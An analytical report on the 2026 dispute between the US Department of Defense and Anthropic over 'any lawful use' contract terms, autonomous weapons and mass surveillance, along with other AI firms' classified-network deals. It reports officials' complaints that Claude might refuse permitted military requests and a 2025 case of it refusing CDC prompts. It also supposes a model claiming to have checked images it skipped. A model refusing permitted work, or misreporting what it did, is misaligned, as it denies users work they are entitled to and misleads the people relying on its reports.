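# AI companies' divided answers to military requests, and how governments can bargain with them one at a time

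## How the US military came to buy frontier AI, and what it asked for

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, pressed the leading American AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. It negotiated with each company separately. Some accepted the standard, and some accepted it with safeguards of their own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems. Such a finding bars the supplier's products from covered defence work. The two sides were still in court late that year.

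### The product, and three ways to limit it

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of data, and it can then summarise a report, write software or answer questions about a photograph. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations as reported uses of Claude in defence and national security agencies. An analyst might have the model read several thousand field reports and find those that mention one ship. A planner might ask it for a supply schedule, and a cyber team might have it search a program's code for flaws.

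Because one model does all of this, a developer cannot tell from the sale how the buyer will use it. The developer can set limits in three ways.

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do. The company writes it alone, can rewrite it, and enforces it by warning a customer or closing an account. A contract term binds both parties, and neither can change it without the other. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that its contracts with the Department exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A technical safeguard is a limit in the product itself, such as training that makes the model decline certain requests, a separate program (a classifier) that screens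 requests and answers, or a requirement that the model run only on cloud servers the developer controls.

A contract can forbid uses that the software doesn't prevent. One of the government's complaints concerned the opposite case, in which a model refuses a request that the contract allows. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior administration official objected that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications, and called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, addresses the same concern. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, it requires agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. Vendors can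 still deliver models with safeguards, but they can't tighten those safeguards afterwards on their own.

Much of the argument concerns classified networks, which are government computer networks cleared for secret material. A developer can run automated checks on what customers type into an ordinary commercial service and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But prompts and answers on a classified network are secret, and only people with a clearance and a reason to look may read them, so the developer largely has to take the customer's word for how the model is used.

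One example of this difficulty came in January 2026, when US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and reportedly used Claude in the operation through Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for the military. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Department, or with partners outside routine technical matters. The accounts conflict, but in neither did Anthropic check its own records for the answer.

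The Department's rules for AI coding tools, in force since 8 September 2026, are consistent with this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data and prompts or train outside models on them, and must let designated authorities audit and monitor use. The rules cover software development and not classified work as such, so they are only indirect evidence of what a supplier sees on a secret network.

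### How the market formed

In June 2024, Anthropic said it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks. Axios likewise describes Claude as the first model the Pentagon brought onto its classified networks. Part of this access came through Palantir, which had partnered with Anthropic by November 2024, so the Pentagon could reach Claude through software it already used.

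In July 2025 the Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report that the stated aim was to speed up the Department's adoption of advanced AI for national security problems. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform where the Department's staff can use commercial models to do research, work on documents, and analyze images and video. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, and the Department later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

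By February 2026 the Department had several suppliers for unclassified work but only one, Anthropic, on a number of classified systems. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) observed that this gave Anthropic some leverage and also exposed it to pressure. The Department used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only in unclassified settings, where all three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. The official who criticised Anthropic to Axios conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The Department was already negotiating with those companies about classified work. By 1 May, as Harris and Cho record, it had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on classified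 systems.

### The request

The Department wanted all four developers to accept the same standard. A memorandum that Hegseth issued in January 2026 had set the standard for its AI contracts as any lawful use, which officials also called "all lawful purposes". According to Axios, the Department insisted on it for both classified and unclassified work, including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

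On 26 February, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted that the Department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic had refused, mass domestic surveillance and the deployment of autonomous weapons, but he still asked for all lawful purposes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the Department meant what it said, it was arguing over who may rule out a use. Its later conduct makes the statement about weapons harder to believe. In early October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command could still keep a person in every decision to fire, so the proposal does not settle whether the statement was true.

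The parties also describe the restrictions differently. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios in February that the talks concerned the company's hard limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to the transcript in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If Michael is right, Anthropic refused a good deal of ordinary military business, rather than only the two uses its spokesperson named.

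### Autonomous weapons in law

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in American weapons and contains no outright ban. When the Department revised it, Michael Horowitz, then the head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

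The directive classifies weapons by the human's role. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a guided missile steers itself to a target the pilot chose. Some autonomous weapons have an operator who watches and can halt an attack.

Whatever the category, designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who sends a weapon into a defined area to look for a defined kind of target may satisfy the rule even though the weapon picks the individual target.

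Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Michael's post) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development. Approval is needed again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the research under secretary. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at incoming objects.

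The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so on a plain reading it would often not apply to a language model that helps analysts find targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a proposal to treat the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

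Directive 3000.09 is Department policy, not an act of Congress, so the Department can rewrite it as long as it tells the defence committees within 30 days. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes one of the order's aims, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and includes his warning against shorter testing and weaker human judgment. During those 90 days, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon's definitions need updating and that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. A company that accepts any lawful use therefore accepts rules that its customer can change, unless the contract fixes them as they stood at signing.

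### Surveillance in law

Several laws govern surveillance of Americans. The Fourth Amendment protects them against unreasonable searches, and acts of Congress set conditions for wiretaps and for demands for information from telephone and internet companies. These rules deal mainly with information the government intercepts or compels someone to hand over, and apply much less to information it buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's past locations from the phone company. The Department's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for location data sold by commercial brokers.

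Such data are plentiful because apps, advertisers and brokers trade in records of where people go and what they buy. The labour of reading all these records used to protect most people. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that existing laws on domestic surveillance do not account for the potential of AI tools, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. According to Carahsoft's summary, NSPM-11 prohibits the use of AI for "unlawful surveillance", which does not restrict lawful purchases of data. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's civil-liberties language as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

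Suppose an agency buys a year of phone-location records for one city. It uses a model to match each phone to the address where it is located overnight, attach a name and a marketing profile from other purchased files, and summarize each resident's movements and regular companions. On the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of the law, the purchase needs no warrant, and no new search takes place when the model joins the files. A court might eventually disagree about the finished summaries. Until one does, a contract for any lawful use would arguably permit the project, which is very close to what Anthropic says it fears.

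### Events from January to early December 2026

Harris and Cho give dates for the 27 February orders, the two lawsuits, the classified agreements in May, the June export controls, and the court rulings in March, August and September.

- January: US forces capture Maduro, reportedly with the help of Claude, and Hegseth issues his memorandum on any lawful use.
- Mid-February: the Department threatens to cut its ties with Anthropic.
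- By 26 February: Hegseth has given Amodei until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use or risk the contract, according to Tech Policy Press.
- 26 February: Anthropic says that it will not accept the Department's demands.
- 27 February: the ultimatum expires at 5:01 p.m., the time given in Briefly's *Scoop*.
- 27 February: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and some others.
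- 27 February: Hegseth follows with his own order to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a sequence set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).
- 27–28 February: OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Department, hours before the United States goes to war with Iran.
- Early March: the Department formally designates Anthropic under two separate statutes, 10 U.S.C. §3252 and 41 U.S.C. §4713.
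- 9 March: Anthropic sues in a federal district court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the §3252 designation and Trump's order.
- April: the D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the §4713 designation while it hears the case.
- 1 May: the Department has agreements with eight technology companies for classified systems.
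- 5 June: Trump signs NSPM-11, which also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, in the words of the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).
- 10 June: a Senate committee approves a defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported.
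- 12 June: the Commerce Department reportedly puts export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifts them on 30 June.
- 8 July: OpenAI publishes its national security principles.
- 27 August: Judge Lin strikes down the §3252 designation for good.
- 11 September: the Department is about to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
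- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upholds the §4713 designation by two votes to one.
- Early October: Hegseth proposes the Autonomous Warfare Command.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, a request covered by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.
- 3 November: Democrats win both chambers of the Congress that meets in January, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount.
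- 18 November: the government urges the court to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
- 20 November: Michael says on CNBC that Anthropic is still a supply-chain risk and that the Department does not use Claude for "war activities".
- 2 December: news breaks of the memo with deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command.
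- About 4 December: congressional leaders have yet to release the final defence bill, which Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports could come within days; Anthropic's rehearing request appears still to be pending.

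## The case for letting the government make any lawful use

### The January memorandum

Hegseth put the Department's policy in writing on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum to senior military and civilian leaders titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026), in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, says it was one of three coordinated memoranda that day. Most of the strategy memorandum concerns speed. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven projects to lead the way. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Michael later said that Anthropic's terms ruled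 out work of this kind.

The contract language comes near the end, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every Department contract for AI services. The deadline was 8 July, and it is unclear whether the under secretary met it. The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* that a procurement official sent buyers standard contract language for AI on 20 October, but that language enforces a separate White House rule on political neutrality.

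Defense One (2026) took the clause to mean that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard the Department applies to force in general. Officers who planned an air strike with a model would face the same legal tests as officers who planned one on paper. They would have to ask whether the target was a military one and whether the likely harm to civilians was excessive.

In an earlier passage, Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns and adopts fastest will win. He concluded that moving too slowly would be more dangerous for the Department than using models with "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour follows what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned model might report that it has checked every satellite image when it has skipped some.

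He did not define the term or estimate either risk. He proposed correcting mistakes quickly, through field experiments and feedback from operators "within days not years". That should work for errors that users notice and survive. But if a model wrongly labels a building as empty, people may die before anyone sends feedback, and if it skips some images without anyone noticing, nobody will report the error.

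### Who answers for the use of force

Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, made the argument from democracy to reporters in February. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). By this argument, an unelected company that can add its own rules on top of these is making public policy.

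This argument holds even if Anthropic's rules are good. A company that can forbid the use of its AI for surveillance it considers abusive could also forbid its use in defending an ally the company's owner dislikes, and voters could not remove the owner. But military officers answer to a civilian secretary and a president. The White House relied on this chain of accountability in NSPM-11, which leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law and the Constitution.

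Hegseth more bluntly called Anthropic's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling" and wrote that Big Tech's "ideological whims" would never hold American troops hostage, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*. In March, after Judge Lin temporarily blocked the administration's measures against Anthropic, Michael went further, writing that her ruling sought to upend the president's role as commander in chief, as Fox News reported in *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities as Anthropic sues Trump*. He overstated the ruling, which did not explicitly require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products.

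"We want guardrails," Michael said, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*, but he wanted suppliers to tune those guardrails for lawful military work. On this view, a developer could still train a model to refuse a private customer's request for help with a bomb, but would have to relax that refusal for an air force planner.

One can object that a company that declines a sale isn't making policy for anyone, since the law stays the same and the Department can buy from another company. In February that was hard to do because Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, so Anthropic's terms worked almost like a regulation there. By May the Department had agreements with eight other companies, and one supplier's refusal could no longer deny it the technology. The democratic argument therefore weakens as the Department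 gains suppliers. The administration says it wants more of them, and in NSPM-11 the White House blamed its predecessors for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

### Losing the software during an operation

Michael also argued that a supplier with its own rules could fail troops under attack. In his longest account, given to Pirate Wires (2026) in early March, he said that when he took over the Department's AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of restrictions, including on planning missile or bomb strikes. Anthropic's general usage policy partly supports this account. Breaking Defense reported that the policy forbids customers to design or produce weapons with Claude and lists battlefield management as a prohibited form of tracking people without their consent.

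Michael negotiated over these terms for three months, largely by putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, and an AI system aims a laser at them because no human could respond in time. Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. By Michael's account, Anthropic said this might be an exception too, but he should call whenever he needed one.

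Anthropic called that "patently false", and Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm it. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the missile exchange to early December and reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

Michael has a point even if nobody ever suggested a phone call. He said he could not know every exception that a department of three million people would need. If a supplier must approve each use that the contract doesn't list, the delay does the most harm in emergencies. But a contract can exempt a whole kind of use in advance, such as defence against incoming missiles. Michael said that Anthropic made an exception for the drone swarm and was amenable on Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly in space. His account is better evidence against approving exceptions one by one than against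 restrictions in general.

Michael called the Maduro raid the "trigger point". He said Anthropic's question to Palantir made the Department fear that, if Anthropic disliked the answer, it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail that stopped an operation. According to Fortune (2026), both the Pentagon and Palantir saw the question as a potential threat to their access. Michael later said on a podcast that for autonomous systems he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026, *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic*).

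*Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a commentary on the litigation, reports that Anthropic denied in court ever having claimed a veto over lawful military decisions. It also says that the company has no technical means of shutting Claude off during a live operation. A supplier can still disrupt military use without an off switch. Its model may refuse a request because of training completed months earlier, when nobody at the company knew of the operation. The supplier may also stop sending new versions, leaving the military's copy out of date.

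The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker repeats. This is some evidence against the fear that a company would cut the military off, because Anthropic had a motive to do so and apparently did not. But Anthropic was also suing the government, which gave it good reason to behave well.

In March the Department told the California court that Anthropic's access to its "warfighting infrastructure" would create an unacceptable risk, and argued that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes both passages. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memorandum of two months earlier. If outsiders or suppliers can easily manipulate a model, the risk from imperfect alignment is larger than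 he acknowledged, and it applies to every supplier. The Department could answer that it trusts the other suppliers more, but that judgment about Anthropic wouldn't show that AI is safe enough to deploy at the speed Hegseth wanted.

### Whether existing law is enough

Michael dismissed the fears about surveillance and autonomous weapons as "red herrings", arguing that existing rules already cover both. He said in February that the country has a robust set of surveillance laws and that the Department complies with them. He also told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance wasn't the Department's business, since "we're not the FBI". But the Department includes the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications on a very large scale, though its targets are supposed to be foreign.

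Amodei worried that a model could combine purchased records into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of many or most citizens. Michael replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet, and asked why the Department could not do the same. This is a fair complaint about the companies' consistency, but it does little to address the risk to citizens, because an AI company cannot prosecute anyone or put them on a watch list. According to Pirate Wires, the Department uses commercially obtained data to fine-tune its AI systems and build better intelligence profiles.

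Michael's argument from democracy is a better answer. It holds that if purchased data need tighter rules, Congress can write them, and that until it does, a company has no authority to write them. But new capabilities can arrive much faster than new laws. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Congress its view of purchased location data in 2021, and Amodei was still complaining about gaps in the law in 2026. Until Congress acts, the Department's standard leaves the decision about whether a new use goes ahead to the government, which is also the party that wants to use the data.

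For weapons, Michael pointed to regulations the Department of Defense has had for years. According to the Department's own summary, Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon be shown to work reliably under realistic conditions and that the people who use it follow the law of war. But Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that people who discuss the subject, including Pentagon officials, often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist.

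Officials have also described their intentions differently. A week after Parnell denied any interest in autonomous weapons, Michael described Golden Dome interceptors that would distinguish a missile from a decoy and shoot the missile down within 90 seconds, which he argued was impractical without automation. Both statements can be true only if Parnell wasn't counting missile defence as an autonomous weapon.

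The Department can also rewrite the directive, since it is the Department's own policy. In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to remove obstacles. He put Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of setting it up. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, so the board may have no power over it. Still, Michael cites the Department's regulations as protection while also being responsible for a board that can waive some of them.

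Presidents can change the rules just as easily. Trump rescinded the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance with one sentence of NSPM-11. Like most such documents, NSPM-11 also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court, and that applies to its bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance too.

The Department can reply that voters choose the president who makes these changes, while a company can rewrite its usage policy without an election. The White House also said that a yearly review of Directive 3000.09 will keep the rules in step with the technology. These are reasonable answers to someone who wants the rules frozen, but they are weaker against a supplier who asks what it is agreeing to, because next year's lawful uses may include some that the Department's own policy forbids today.

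### Software and missiles

Much of this argument rests on a comparison with arms makers, which officials tend to imply rather than state. A company that builds a missile has no say in where the military fires it. The commander is responsible for choosing the target, and the manufacturer is responsible for making sure the missile works. Michael came close to the comparison on CNBC in November, when he asked who was in the Department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He was arguing that weapons developers cannot rely on a model whose terms forbid weapons development.

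A missile maker delivers a finished product, which the buyer tests for a narrow purpose. Modern weapons do contain software, but an AI developer may replace its whole model several times a year, and each version can refuse different requests or make different mistakes. Hegseth's memorandum ties the military more closely to this cycle. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made that a main criterion for future purchases.

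The developer may also know more than the buyer about how the model fails. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the technology is complicated and "fails in unpredictable ways". She hoped that Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid was meant to help the military use Claude safely. Michael thought the company was seeking classified information. Both could be right, since a developer may need to know about an operation to find out why its model failed.

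The administration addresses the problem of changing software in NSPM-11, which bars unapproved changes and tells agencies to enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means". Hegseth also told program managers to buy modular systems so that they can replace one supplier's component with another's. These measures make a model a little more like a missile in a warehouse, because the Department holds a known version and decides when to change it.

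Control over updates also makes the 30-day target harder to meet. Somebody has to test how a new version's behaviour has changed before the Department can sensibly approve it, and Hegseth wanted testing to cause fewer delays. Such control also does not give the Department the developer's knowledge of the model, so it would have to build that expertise itself or keep asking the supplier.

### The companies that accepted

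Elon Musk's xAI is the first company known to have accepted the standard for classified work. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that a defence official confirmed the agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth was due to meet Amodei. About a week earlier, an unnamed official had told Axios that one of Anthropic's three rivals, presumably xAI, had agreed to the terms.

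The company gave no public reasons and did not respond to Axios. Its other business with the Pentagon suggests that it had few objections to weapons work. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) describes xAI as the only frontier developer to bid in a contest for autonomous drone software, apart from OpenAI, whose limited bid excluded drone control and target selection. In *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, Abdullahi (2026) wrote that xAI reportedly embraced the terms "without reservation", but he was relying on Axios, which reported only that xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard. The contract may contain details that neither described.

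The Department announced the larger group of agreements on 1 May in a release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, and Reflection is a newer start-up that Nvidia backs. Press counts vary because the first version of the list had seven names and the Department added Oracle that afternoon (Breaking Defense, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) gives six because it treats separately Google, whose deal the press had reported earlier that week.

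According to the release, the companies will deploy their products for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Department's labels for systems that hold classified data. The Department published none of the contracts. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials did not disclose what the contracts were worth, when the products would be deployed or which models would run first.

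The eight companies may therefore not all have accepted the same terms. OpenAI says its contracts exclude certain uses, so a company on this list can evidently still have some limits. SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle do not seem to have published any limits for this work. Several of them are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models, and their agreements may mostly cover the machines that run other developers' models.

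In its release, the Department stated the companies' reasons for them, writing that they "share the conviction that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security". A company could believe that and still want restrictions. The next sentence is closer to the dispute, because there the Department says that American leadership depends on developers who allow the "full and effective use" of their products.

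At least one signatory, Microsoft, had sided with Anthropic in court. On 10 March it submitted a proposed brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order (Microsoft, 2026), and seven weeks later it was on the Department's list. Its signature shows that it was willing to sell to the Department, but is poor evidence that it agreed with the Department's treatment of Anthropic.

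The secrecy of these contracts also weakens Michael's argument from democracy. He wants Congress to set the limits, and for that its members need to know how the Department uses the models. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in her 2 July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) to how little the Department was telling Congress and the public about that use.

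## The case for refusing particular uses

### Support for the military, with two exceptions

Anthropic accepted that AI companies have a role in war. On 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He said the company had been the first to supply frontier models to the National Laboratories, the government's research centres for nuclear weapons and energy. He also said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

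That is his own account, but court records confirm that Anthropic did a good deal for the military. Judge Lin set out the undisputed facts in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's work had fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

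The policy had always forbidden fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei gave a different reason for opposing each. Better models could remove his objection to the weapons but would only make the surveillance he fears easier.

### Weapons and unreliable models

Amodei opposes using today's frontier models to run fully autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. He argues that the models are too unreliable, so Anthropic would be putting American troops and civilians at risk. He does not object to such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

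Judge Lin recorded part of the reasoning as undisputed. Language models can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. An analyst who receives a bad summary can go back to the original reports, but if a model flying an armed drone mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, nobody can correct it before it fires.

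Amodei added that these weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". He said he had offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable, but that the Department had not accepted.

The Department can answer that it tests weapons itself, and that its own rules would keep Claude out of a weapon if Claude failed the tests. Anthropic's ban would then make a difference only if Claude passed, when it would deny troops a weapon that works. Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarized the Department's position that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

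This is a good answer as long as the tests are thorough and nobody can skip them. But the deputy secretary can waive the review of autonomous weapons, and Hegseth wanted testing to create fewer obstacles. Anthropic also knows things about the model that the Department doesn't. Lin quotes a 15 January email to Michael in which Amodei wrote that his proposals came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. A developer's warning that its own product isn't ready is worth taking seriously, partly because the developer loses business by giving it.

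### Surveillance that the law allows

Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but not for mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that to the extent such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

His example was the government's purchase of Americans' personal records without a warrant. He noted that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged privacy concerns about the practice and that members of Congress from both parties have opposed it.

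In Amodei's view, the harm to a citizen comes from the profile that a model can assemble from such records, while the law mostly governs how the agency got each piece of data. An agency could follow every rule and still end up with a profile that Congress might never have allowed if asked. So the Department's assurance that it follows the law does not address his concern.

Amodei was guessing, though, about what Congress would do. Its members have known about the purchase of location data since at least 2021 and have not stopped it. He took their inaction as a sign that the law has not caught up, but it could also be a decision to leave the practice alone. His case does not depend entirely on this guess, because a company can decline to help with a use without showing that Congress would ban it, and if he is wrong, the government can still do the work with another model.

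In practice, he used both reasons for both exceptions. According to Lin, he also worried that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", a concern about reliability. In a January essay, he had called for "bright red lines" on both autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government that can use force without soldiers does not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. If that is part of his objection, a more reliable model would not fully address it.

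### Whether the exceptions had blocked anything

Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had "not been a barrier to accelerating the adoption and use of our models" in the armed forces. If so, the Department was threatening a supplier over restrictions that had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

Some of the evidence supports him. While the restrictions were in force, the Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top-secret work, and the Department then signed the contract of July 2025. Lin also records Anthropic's statement that, outside the talks over usage terms, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. She mentions one case, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.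 Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The problem did not involve weapons, surveillance or the version of Claude for national security customers.

But Anthropic was poorly placed to know whether its contract had led anyone to drop a plan, because it cannot see the Department's prompts. If an officer read the contract and gave up on an autonomous drone, Anthropic would probably never have heard about it. The Department could have found such a case, but Michael's best-known examples, the drone swarm and the hypersonic missiles, were hypothetical.

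Even if Amodei was right that the exceptions had never stopped anything, that helps his case less than it seems to. It would also mean that the exceptions had not yet protected anyone. The Department and Anthropic were arguing about what the military would want to do next, and the Department's past use of Claude is weak evidence about that.

### How much Anthropic refused

Michael described a much wider refusal that covered battlefield management and weapons development. In a November CNBC interview, he attributed both bans to Anthropic's "terms of service", according to a transcript published by Freedom Bunker.

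His description fits Anthropic's general usage policy, but not what Anthropic was offering the Department by the end of the talks. In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction for the Department and its contractors and subcontractors. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic "agreed to eliminate most restrictions" and in the end insisted on keeping only its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

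Michael may have been thinking of the contractors, since he also complained on CNBC that the companies supporting the Department can't use Claude for what they need. Anthropic's concessions presumably never took effect because the talks failed, so a missile maker that buys Claude commercially would still be under the general policy. If so, Michael was right about the terms such a company faces today but wrong to present them as what Anthropic had insisted on.

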